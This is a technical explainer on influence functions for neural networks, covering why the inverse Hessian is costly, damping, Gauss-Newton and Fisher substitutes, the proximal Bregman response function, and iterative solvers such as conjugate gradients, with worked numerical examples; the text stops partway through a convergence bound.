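# Scalable inverse-Hessian approximations for influence functions

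## What influence functions compute and why the inverse Hessian is the obstacle

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples carried slightly more or less weight. The idea dates from the 1970s and comes from robust statistics, the study of how far single observations can move an estimate. Statisticians first applied it to small problems. A 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg, for example, had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to neural networks, to explain individual predictions and find mislabelled training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, to search the training text for passages that made a given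 answer more likely.

The direct way to measure what a training example contributed is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models, which takes one training run per example. Influence functions replace the retraining with a formula, but the formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column for every model parameter. For a modern network, this matrix is too large to store, let alone invert.

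### Gradients, the Hessian and curvature

A neural network is a function with p adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. Training adjusts them to lower a loss L(z,θ), a number that measures how badly the model does on an example z. With n training examples z₁, …, zₙ, the quantity that training lowers is the average

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ,θ).

The gradient ∇J(θ) is a list of p slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the average loss rises as that parameter increases, and at a minimum every slope is zero. The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of J. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j increases, so large entries mean the loss surface bends sharply.

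The curvature of the loss is easiest to describe along the Hessian's eigenvectors. Multiplying an eigenvector by H only rescales it, and the scaling factor, its eigenvalue, is the curvature in that direction. From a minimum, a step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ raises the loss by about ½σt². A step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 if σ is 100, but by only about 0.00005 if σ is 0.01. When σ is that small, the parameters could move far in that direction with almost no effect on the training loss.

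### Deriving the influence formula

Let θ* minimise J, and let θ(ε) minimise J(θ) + εL(z,θ), the training objective with extra weight ε on an example z. Setting ε = 1/n adds a copy of z to the data, and ε = −1/n removes z if it was already there. Koh and Liang want the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0. A compact derivation, close to the one in *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), has four steps.

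1. At the new minimum the slopes of the new objective are zero: ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z,θ(ε)) = 0.
2. This holds for every small ε, so both sides have the same derivative with respect to ε. Differentiating and then setting ε = 0 gives H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z,θ*) = 0. The term containing the second derivative of L(z,θ) carries a factor ε and drops out.
3. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z,θ*).
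4. For any measured quantity f(θ), such as the loss on a test example or the log-probability of a sentence, the chain rule gives df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z,θ*).

The last expression is the influence score of z on f. Multiplying it by 1/n predicts the change in f from adding a copy of z, and multiplying it by −1/n predicts the change from removing z. A positive score means that upweighting z raises f, which is bad if f is a loss and good if f is the probability of a correct answer. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, as do Grosse and colleagues. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, leave it out, and so do Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, who point out that the sign flips when the score describes removing an example instead of upweighting it. A reader who compares two published rankings without checking their sign conventions may read one of them in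 reverse order.

The derivation assumes that J has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that H has an inverse. Koh and Liang ensure the single minimum and the inverse by assuming that J is strictly convex, shaped like a single bowl, with positive curvature at the bottom in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks generally do not. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that a network with more parameters than training examples has many minima, and the one that training finds depends on where it started. Engineers also stop training early to save computing time or avoid overfitting. The slopes in step 1 then do not start at zero, and some eigenvalues of H may be zero or negative.

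Bae and colleagues removed single training examples, retrained the model, and compared the results with the influence estimates. The estimates agreed well with retraining for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain fully connected networks. They did closely match the proximal Bregman response function, which describes a change that stays near the current weights and outputs. So even with an exact inverse Hessian, the formula would not perfectly predict the effect of retraining a neural network.

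### The size of the matrix

Koh and Liang also described the computational problem that later work has tried to solve. Forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. The np² term arises because each of the n examples contributes a p × p matrix of second derivatives to the average, and the p³ term is what inverting a p × p matrix usually takes.

Their logistic regression on handwritten digits has 7,840 parameters, so H has about 61 million entries and takes up about 250 megabytes at four bytes per entry, which an ordinary computer can handle. ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23.6 million parameters, is small by current standards, but its Hessian would take up 2.2 petabytes. *Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) treats that matrix as infeasible to work with. A language model with 7 billion parameters fits in 28 gigabytes, but its Hessian has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries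 and would take up about 200 exabytes. Inverting it would take roughly 3.4 × 10²⁹ operations, or about 11,000 years on a machine that sustained 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, not the inverse itself. This product, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), is a vector of p numbers, one for each model parameter. Computing it for a given gradient v means solving Hx = v for x.

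Software can compute Hv for any vector v without forming H, using about as much compute as two gradients. Granziol and Juarev (2026) used such products in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* to study language models with up to 100 billion parameters. Recovering x from Hx is harder. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA do it by combining many Hessian-vector products. The main alternative is to replace H with a matrix whose structure makes it easy to invert.

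### Damping

Hong and colleagues describe the Hessian as ill-conditioned as well as large, meaning that its largest and smallest eigenvalues differ by many orders of magnitude. Inversion turns each eigenvalue σ into 1/σ, so a Hessian with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse, and an eigenvalue of one millionth makes the inverse multiply any component along its eigenvector by a million. Inversion also amplifies any error in estimating such a small eigenvalue.

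The standard remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI before inverting, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. This adds λ to every eigenvalue. Koh and Liang needed damping for a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 training iterations, the network had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they set λ to 0.01. Across the 100 most influential training images, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes they measured by removing each image and training further. This correlation is encouraging for a case that violates the method's assumptions, but the network was very small.

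Damping also changes what the score estimates. Bae and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the training objective, where θ* is the current parameters. A larger λ makes the calculation more stable but also keeps the parameters closer to θ*, so the score estimates a more local effect.

Nor does damping cure every negative eigenvalue. With λ = 0.1, an eigenvalue of −0.05 becomes 0.05, but one of −0.3 becomes −0.2, and the calculation still treats that direction as curving downwards. For this reason researchers usually damp a substitute for H that has no negative eigenvalues. Writing C for whichever curvature matrix they choose, the score in its practical form is

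−∇f(θ)ᵀ(C + λI)⁻¹∇L(z,θ).

### An example with three directions

In coordinates that follow the eigenvectors of C, the formula splits into a sum. If the query gradient ∇f has components q₁, q₂, … and the training gradient ∇L has components g₁, g₂, …, the score is

−Σₖ qₖgₖ / (σₖ + λ).

Suppose a model has three parameters and its curvature matrix has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01. The damping is 0.1, and both gradients are (1,1,1) in the eigenvector basis. The table lists each direction's contribution to the influence, without the overall minus sign.

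| Eigenvalue | After damping | Contribution with damping | Contribution without damping | Contribution with the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 9.09 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | | 10.01 | 101.01 | 3 |

The exact damped score is −10.01, and 9.09 of its magnitude comes from the flattest direction. The training example's gradient is equally large in all three directions, so the parameters move furthest where the curvature is smallest. Koh and Liang describe this curvature as the resistance of the other training points. One example can therefore move the model a long way in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrain.

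Damping acts almost entirely on the flat direction, cutting its contribution from 100 to 9.09 while leaving that of the steepest direction nearly unchanged. The computed influence therefore depends heavily on λ, and it comes mainly from the part of the spectrum that is hardest to estimate.

The last column replaces the whole damped matrix with the identity, so the score becomes the dot product of the two gradients. This takes almost no computation, and Sindlinger and colleagues include a version of it, called GradSim, among the methods they test. The result here has magnitude 3 instead of 10.01. Users mostly want to rank training examples, so this would hardly matter if every score shrank by the same factor, but the factor varies. A second training example with gradient (3,0,0) also has a dot product of 3 with the query, while its exact score has magnitude 0.03. The dot product therefore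 ranks the two examples equally, although the first has more than 300 times the influence of the second.

Koh and Liang found an example of this failure in a logistic regression that separates images of the digits 1 and 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, and every image with the other label appeared harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative either. Many of the harmful training images actually had the same label as the test image, and only the full formula identified them as harmful.

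The eigenvalues of a real network can be spread more widely than those in the example. For a ResNet-50 trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, Vigna and Bontemps estimated eight large eigenvalues, from 828.6 down to 20.5, and a median of 0.0134 for the many small ones. The largest is about 62,000 times that median, whereas the largest eigenvalue in the example is only 10,000 times the smallest. They used small batches of images, and their estimate of the largest eigenvalue varied by a factor of about 1.5 between runs, which is far too little to bring the ratio down to 10,000.

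### Two separate costs

A typical user has a few queries, meaning a few quantities f to explain, and a very large number of training examples. The order of the multiplications then matters a great deal. Computing (C + λI)⁻¹∇L(z,θ) for each training example would require one IHVP per example. Because C is symmetric, one can instead compute

s = (C + λI)⁻¹∇f(θ)

once for the query, and then obtain the score of each training example as −s·∇L(zᵢ,θ), an ordinary dot product. With 10 queries and a million training examples, this means 10 IHVPs instead of a million. Koh and Liang introduced this ordering for neural networks, and Grosse and colleagues count it among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

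The remaining computation is in the IHVPs and the training gradients. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that an iterative solver may need thousands of steps for a single query. After that, scoring one training example takes only one more gradient and a dot product. Finding the most influential examples in the whole dataset, which is the more common goal, requires the gradient of every example, and so a full backward pass over the training data.

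For a large language model, computing the training gradients can cost more than computing the IHVP, and a faster IHVP does not reduce that cost. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining the model, which meant millions of dollars for the models of 2023. A naive implementation would repeat that computation for each new query. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) avoids this by saving the gradients for reuse. But each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one gradient takes up 28 gigabytes and a million take up 28 petabytes, so storing them requires heavy compression.

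### Measuring accuracy with the linear datamodeling score

Approximating the inverse introduces error, so researchers need a way to measure how much it matters. The natural test, comparing scores with the effect of removing one example, is unreliable for neural networks because that effect is small and training runs on identical data already differ due to random initial weights and batch order. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests larger changes to the training data and has since become the standard measure.

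Researchers first draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of it, commonly half. They train a fresh model on each subset with several random seeds and average the measured values of f for a given query to reduce noise. The attribution method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in it, which requires no retraining. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and measured values across the subsets, averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means its ranking is almost unrelated to the measured one.

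The LDS depends only on rank order, so multiplying all scores by a positive constant does not change it. Adding up the scores assumes that the examples in a group do not interact, so a low LDS may be due to interactions between examples rather than a poor approximation of the inverse Hessian.

The test requires retraining many models. Park and colleagues advise using 100 to 500, and the benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, use 50. For one experiment, Wang and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The compute this takes limits the LDS to small models.

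The measured correlation also depends on the number of seeds. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that leftover training noise pulls it towards zero. For the Pearson correlation, the measured value equals the noise-free value divided by √(1 + r/R), where R is the number of seeds per subset and r is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. Vary and colleagues estimate r at 3.43 for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and at 0.39 for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. With five seeds, a method whose noise-free correlation is 0.65 on both tasks would score about 0.50 on the first and 0.63 on the second. LDS values are therefore safest to compare within one experiment, where every method is scored against the same retrained models. By estimating the noise and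 correcting for it, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

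## Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix

Researchers usually replace the Hessian H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which has no negative eigenvalues. Klochkov and Liu (2024) note in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* that the negative eigenvalues of H are sometimes too large in magnitude for damping to correct. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes damping and inverting G as standard practice.

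Replacing H with G guarantees that the damped inverse exists, but G is as large as H, so inverting it still takes too much computation. For common losses, G also equals the Fisher matrix, which is an average of products of gradients. Approximations that require less computation, such as K-FAC, rely on that equality.

### Splitting the Hessian into G and R

A network's loss combines two functions. The network turns an input x into K outputs h(θ,x), and a loss function ℓ compares those outputs with the label y, so L(z,θ) = ℓ(h(θ,x), y). In a classifier the outputs are logits, raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. The derivation needs three quantities for each example:

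- r, the output gradient, holds the K slopes of ℓ with respect to the outputs.
- B, the output Hessian, is the K × K matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs.
- M, the Jacobian, is the K × p matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each parameter.

The chain rule gives ∇L = Mᵀr. Both factors depend on θ, so differentiating again produces two terms. One arises because r changes when the outputs move, the other because M changes when the network itself bends:

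∇²L = MᵀBM + Σₖ rₖ∇²hₖ.

Averaging over the n training examples gives H = G + R, where

G = (1/n) Σᵢ MᵢᵀBᵢMᵢ and R = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ∇²hₖ(θ,xᵢ).

G contains the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, mapped into parameter space by the Jacobian. The residual R contains the curvature of the network itself, with each output's second derivatives multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. If the outputs were linear in the parameters, every ∇²hₖ would be zero and H would equal G.

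We can see the difference in a two-weight network considered by Hong and colleagues, h = w₂·ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose x = 1, both weights are 1, and the loss is ½(h − y)². The output is 1, the Jacobian is (1,1), and all four entries of G are 1. The output is linear in each weight separately, so R has zeros on its diagonal. Its off-diagonal entries equal the output gradient, 1 − y.

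| Label y | Output gradient | Off-diagonal entry of H | Eigenvalues of H | Eigenvalues of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and −1 | 2 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |

The residual gives H a negative eigenvalue when the label is 0, and adds positive curvature in a direction where G has none when the label is 2. Dropping R therefore removes information as well as instability, which is why Hong and colleagues caution against assuming that R never matters for influence functions. A later section covers the measured loss of accuracy.

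### Why G has no negative eigenvalues

For any direction v in parameter space, vᵀGv is the average of (Mv)ᵀB(Mv) over training examples. To first order, Mv is the change in the outputs when the parameters move along v. If the loss is convex in the outputs, B has no negative eigenvalues, so no term in the average is negative.

Squared error is convex in this sense, and so is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct label. For softmax with cross-entropy, B = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. For any vector u, uᵀBu is the variance of u's entries under the probabilities p, so it cannot be negative. R is not guaranteed to be positive semidefinite, because output gradients can have either sign.

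G can still have zero eigenvalues. These correspond to directions in parameter space along which small changes leave the training predictions unchanged, and a network with far more parameters than training examples has many such directions. G therefore still needs damping before it can be inverted.

### When the residual stops mattering

R shrinks as the output gradients shrink. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between H and G using the total size of the output gradients and a limit on how sharply the network's outputs can curve. The gap is zero if the model fits every training example perfectly.

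This condition is stricter than reaching a minimum of the training loss. At a minimum, the parameter gradients average to zero across examples, but individual output gradients can remain large. A language model cannot predict every next word perfectly, because the same text can continue in several ways. Its residual can still be small if its probabilities match the frequencies of the actual continuations, because the output gradients then average to zero in each context. Kunstner and colleagues show that G approaches H in this case too, given enough data and a model able to represent the true distribution, but they consider these requirements unlikely to hold in practice.

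The guarantee is more limited for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. As in the example above, the outputs' second derivatives vanish within a single layer but not across two layers. Hong and colleagues conclude that G and H therefore have identical diagonal blocks, where each block covers one layer's parameters. For such a network, dropping R adds no further error to a method like K-FAC, which already discards the interactions between layers.

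Every ∇²hₖ is also small in very wide networks with suitable initialisation and a small learning rate, because their outputs stay close to a linear function of the parameters throughout training. Bae and colleagues saw a related effect in networks with 16 to 8,192 units per layer, where the error from treating the network as linear fell as the width grew.

### The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher

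The Fisher matrix F comes from statistics, where it describes how sensitive a model's predicted distribution is to its parameters. To compute it, one takes each training input, samples a label ŷ from the model's own predictions, and forms the outer product of the resulting log-likelihood gradient with itself. F is the average over inputs and possible sampled labels:

F = (1/n) Σᵢ E[∇log p(ŷ|xᵢ) ∇log p(ŷ|xᵢ)ᵀ], with ŷ drawn from p(·|xᵢ).

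For softmax with cross-entropy, the output gradient is p − t, where t has a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues use this to show that F equals G. When the model samples the label, t has mean p, so the average of (p − t)(p − t)ᵀ is the covariance of t, diag(p) − ppᵀ, which equals B. Multiplying by the Jacobian on both sides gives MᵀBM, which is the example's contribution to both F and G.

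The Gauss-Newton matrix also equals the Fisher matrix F for squared error with a Gaussian model of fixed variance, provided the loss is scaled to match that variance. Kunstner and colleagues attribute the equality to the exponential family, the class of distributions that includes both cases, because the Hessian of the loss with respect to the model's output does not depend on the label. Averaging over labels drawn from the model, as F does, therefore gives the same curvature as using the real labels.

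The empirical Fisher replaces the sampled labels with the training labels. It is convenient because training already computes the gradients for those labels. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) criticizes the common practice of calling it the Fisher or even the Gauss-Newton matrix, since it is generally neither.

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives class A a probability of 0.9 on some input. The output gradient is (−0.1, 0.1) if the label is A and (0.9, −0.9) if it is B. The outer products of these gradients with themselves are 0.01 and 0.81 times the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The Fisher matrix averages the outer products over labels sampled from the model, so it is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 times the same matrix. This agrees with diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose first entry is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09.

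The empirical Fisher uses only the actual label. If that label is A, its multiple is 0.01, a ninth of the correct value. If the label is B, it is 0.81, nine times the correct value. These errors would cancel over many similar inputs if A were correct for 90% of them. But a network that has memorised its training set is right nearly every time, so the multiple is usually too small.

| Probability of the correct class | Multiple in the Fisher matrix | Multiple in the empirical Fisher |
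|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The distortion is uneven, so rescaling cannot undo it. Uncertain examples might determine the curvature in one direction and confident ones in another. In the first and last rows, the true curvatures differ by a factor of about 25, but the empirical Fisher curvatures differ by a factor of 2,500. Without damping, an influence score would then exaggerate the second direction's contribution 99-fold.

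Kunstner and colleagues found that the difference between the empirical and true Fisher can matter even for linear models. On a housing-price regression, steps computed with the two matrices sometimes pointed in almost opposite directions. Their experiments concern optimisation, where the empirical Fisher may still help by damping noisy gradients, but that benefit has no obvious counterpart in influence estimation. Estimating the true Fisher also takes no more computation, because one label per input, sampled from the model, gives an unbiased estimate. Grosse and colleagues use sampled labels for this reason and call the resulting gradients pseudo-gradients, to distinguish them from the training gradients in the influence score.

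### Summing the loss over tokens

For a language model, one training example contains many predictions, because the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its T tokens. Training code usually reports the average instead, and a Fisher matrix computed from that average no longer equals G.

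Suppose we sample a label independently at every position, keeping the real preceding text as context. Position t contributes a pseudo-gradient gₜ, and the sequence's pseudo-gradient is the sum g₁ + … + g_T. Because each gₜ has mean zero and the labels are independent, products of gradients from different positions average to zero. The expected outer product of the summed gradient is therefore the sum of the terms MₜᵀBₜMₜ, which is also the sequence's contribution to G.

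Averaging the loss over a sequence's T tokens divides each gradient by T, and so divides the outer product of gradients by T². It divides the output Hessian, and hence the Gauss-Newton matrix G, only by T. The matrix computed as the Fisher is therefore G/T. With sequences of 512 tokens and damping λ, the program inverts G/512 + λI, which equals (G + 512λI)/512, so it ranks training examples as if the damping were 512 times stronger. If the sequences have different lengths, the factor varies too, and no single change to λ corrects it.

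Klochkov and Liu avoid the problem by treating each token, together with its context, as a separate training example. Averaging is then harmless, provided the program computes the outer product for each token before averaging.

### The proximal Bregman response function

So far G has appeared as an approximation to H. Bae and colleagues justified it differently, by finding a problem whose solution damped Gauss-Newton influence matches exactly to first order. That solution is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 overview of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a remedy for the original influence formula's poor performance on neural networks.

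Let θˢ be the model's current parameters, whether or not training has converged. In the form that Grosse and colleagues use, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(h(θ,xᵢ), h(θˢ,xᵢ)) + εL(z,θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The second term is the extra weight on the chosen example, and the third is the damping penalty, both as before. The first term replaces the training loss. It averages a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs h have moved from the current outputs hˢ:

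D(h,hˢ) = ℓ(h,y) − ℓ(hˢ,y) − ∇ℓ(hˢ,y)ᵀ(h − hˢ).

This is the height of the loss above its tangent at the current outputs. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so D cannot be negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed. For the squared error ½‖h − y‖², it reduces to ½‖h − hˢ‖². For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current predictions to the new ones. The true label cancels out in both cases. If a model currently gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the Bregman term is lowest at 0.7, whereas the training loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1.

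At ε = 0, the current parameters therefore minimise the whole objective, even if training stopped early. The earlier derivation of the influence formula now applies, with the second derivatives of the new objective in place of H. Splitting those derivatives into two parts, as before, gives G plus a residual. This time the residual is exactly zero, because D has zero slope at the current outputs. The damping penalty adds λI, and the result is

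dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z,θˢ).

The chain rule then gives the practical score with C = G. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes this score as the exact influence for a different object, rather than an approximation to the original one. The formula is still only a derivative, so a finite change in an example's weight can move the PBRF away from the linear prediction.

### Where the disagreement with retraining comes from

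Earlier researchers had concluded from poor agreement with leave-one-out retraining that influence functions were fragile in deep networks. Bae and colleagues asked how much of the disagreement came from calculation errors and how much from comparing answers to different questions. They moved from full retraining to the influence estimate in five steps and measured the change at each one:

1. The warm-start gap comes from resuming training at θˢ instead of at the original random weights.
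2. The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman term, so that further training no longer changes the model by itself.
4. The linearization error comes from replacing the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one.
5. The solver error comes from computing the IHVP with the iterative solver LiSSA.

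They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from models trained on several tasks. For five of those models, the table gives the average distance between the network's outputs before and after each step. The scales of the outputs differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
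| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three steps change the quantity being estimated, and they account for nearly all of the distance. The influence estimate differs from the PBRF only because of linearization and solver error. These two errors are largest for the transformer, and even there they make up only about 5% of the total across the five steps.

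Bae and colleagues also compared predicted changes in loss, because output distances do not show whether a method gets those right. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and full retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while the correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, falling to 0.52 for one small convolutional network. Each figure is rough because it comes from 20 removals per network, but the difference between retraining and the PBRF is too large and consistent to be sampling error.

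The relative sizes of the errors also depend on the damping strength and the number of examples removed. Stronger damping made the linear system easier to solve and kept the model where the linear approximation holds, but it widened the proximity gap. Removing larger groups of examples sharply increased the linearization error. The close match with the PBRF therefore applies to small changes in the data and may not hold when a large part of the training set is deleted.

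### Whether the PBRF is the right question

Someone who asks whether a model would have given an answer without a certain training document usually has retraining in mind. The PBRF instead describes a model close to the current one that keeps most of its predictions. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect influence functions to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) or a global reorganisation of the model's internal representations. They test how well their estimates match the PBRF, but not how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand.

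The choice of reference also affects what an evaluation can establish. Klochkov and Liu treat the PBRF as ground truth, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it to evaluate estimates for groups of examples. Comparing against the PBRF is a sensible way to find errors in a solver or a linear approximation, because the PBRF is well defined and takes less compute than retraining. But a method could match the PBRF perfectly and still fail to predict what a retrained model would do.

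Bae and colleagues reply that many uses do not require an exact prediction of retraining. For example, the PBRF can be used directly to find mislabelled or unusually influential examples. They also argue that retraining is a flawed standard for a model whose training stopped early, because much of the measured change comes from training for longer and would have occurred even if the example had not been removed.

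Wang and colleagues found evidence that the two questions are less separate than the leave-one-out results suggest. Using accurately computed damped Gauss-Newton influence, they reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging scores over several trained models. The LDS compares predictions with actual retraining, so local influence scores can evidently predict part of what retraining does. But this evidence comes from small models, and it does not resolve Grosse and colleagues' concern about circuits and reorganisation in large ones.

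## Solving for the product iteratively with conjugate gradients and LiSSA

With G in place of H, computing the IHVP for a query means solving Ax = v, where A = G + λI and v is the query's gradient. Iterative solvers do this without storing or inverting G. They start from a guess for x, multiply it by A, compare the result with v and correct the guess. Conjugate gradients, the classical solver, takes few steps but needs accurate products. LiSSA works with products computed from small random batches but may take thousands of steps. Neither solver assumes anything about the structure of G, so both can approach the exact damped score if they run long enough.

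### Multiplying by a curvature matrix without forming it

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Automatic differentiation, the technique software uses to compute gradients, can compute Hv exactly. It first computes the gradient ∇J(θ) and takes its dot product with v, which gives a single number. It then differentiates that number with respect to θ. Entry j of the result is Σᵢ vᵢ ∂²J/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, which is entry j of Hv, and the program never handles anything larger than a vector of p numbers.

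The two-weight network from the previous section illustrates this. With input 1 and label 0, its loss is ½(w₁w₂)². For v = (1,0), the dot product of the gradient with v is w₁w₂², whose derivatives are w₂² and 2w₁w₂. When both weights are 1, these derivatives equal 1 and 2, the first column of H.

Granziol and Juarev instead compare the gradient at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇J(θ + εv) − ∇J(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

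This finite-difference method takes two ordinary gradient computations, so it runs on existing training software. The step ε must be small enough that both gradients come from points near θ, but not so small that subtracting two nearly equal vectors leaves mostly rounding error. For a v of length 1, Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best step is 0.001 to 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic, with a typical error of about 10⁻⁵. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the best step is about 0.1 and the error about 10⁻². On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the large eigenvalues stood out clearly only for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001, lower than estimated.

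For influence functions we usually want Gv. Since G is an average of terms MᵀBM, the program can apply the three factors from right to left. Klochkov and Liu do this with three forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Two forward passes estimate Mv, the change in the outputs as the parameters move along v, as [h(θ + δv) − h(θ − δv)] / 2δ, with δ = 0.01.
2. A third forward pass, at θ itself, gives the predicted probabilities p. Multiplying a vector u by B = diag(p) − ppᵀ then means multiplying u by p entry by entry and subtracting (pᵀu)p, so B never has to be stored either.
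3. One backward pass from the outputs, weighted by B(Mv), multiplies by Mᵀ.

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. A gradient therefore takes about as much as three forward passes, this product about five, and the finite-difference product with H about six. Klochkov and Liu's code can run LiSSA on language models with 7 billion parameters on a single machine with four A100 GPUs.

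### The product as the bottom of a bowl

Both solvers rest on the same restatement of the problem. Consider the quadratic function

q(x) = ½xᵀAx − vᵀx.

The gradient of q is Ax − v, which is zero exactly when x = A⁻¹v. Every eigenvalue of A is positive, so q is strictly convex and its only minimum is at this point, the IHVP. With H in place of G, a single eigenvalue of H below −λ would make q decrease without bound in one direction, and a solver minimizing q would diverge in that direction.

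The difficulty of the problem depends on the condition number κ of A, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. In the three-direction example from the first section, the damped eigenvalues are 100.1, 1.1 and 0.11, so κ is 910. With κ this large, a step short enough to avoid overshooting in the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest. Preconditioning, for instance with Kronecker factors, reduces κ before the solver starts.

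### Conjugate gradients

Hestenes and Stiefel published the method of conjugate gradients in 1952. It starts at x = 0 with the residual r = v − Ax, which points in the direction of steepest descent, and uses r as its first search direction d. Each iteration then does the following:

1. It computes Ad, the only expensive operation.
2. It moves to the lowest point of the bowl along d, by adding τd to x, where τ = rᵀr / dᵀAd.
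3. It updates the residual to r′ = r − τAd.
4. It sets the next direction to r′ + βd, where β = r′ᵀr′ / rᵀr.

The choice of β makes each new direction conjugate to all earlier ones, meaning dᵢᵀAdⱼ = 0 for any two of them. Moving along one direction therefore never undoes progress made along another. In exact arithmetic, the method reaches the solution in at most as many steps as A has distinct eigenvalues.

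The example has three parameters, so three steps of conjugate gradients suffice. Both gradients are (1,1,1), so the magnitude of the influence score is the sum of the entries of x.

| Step | Steep direction | Middle direction | Flat direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 9.09 | 10.01 |

A neural network has far too many eigenvalues for the method to finish exactly, so the rate of convergence matters more. After k steps, the error is at most

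2·[(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]ᵏ

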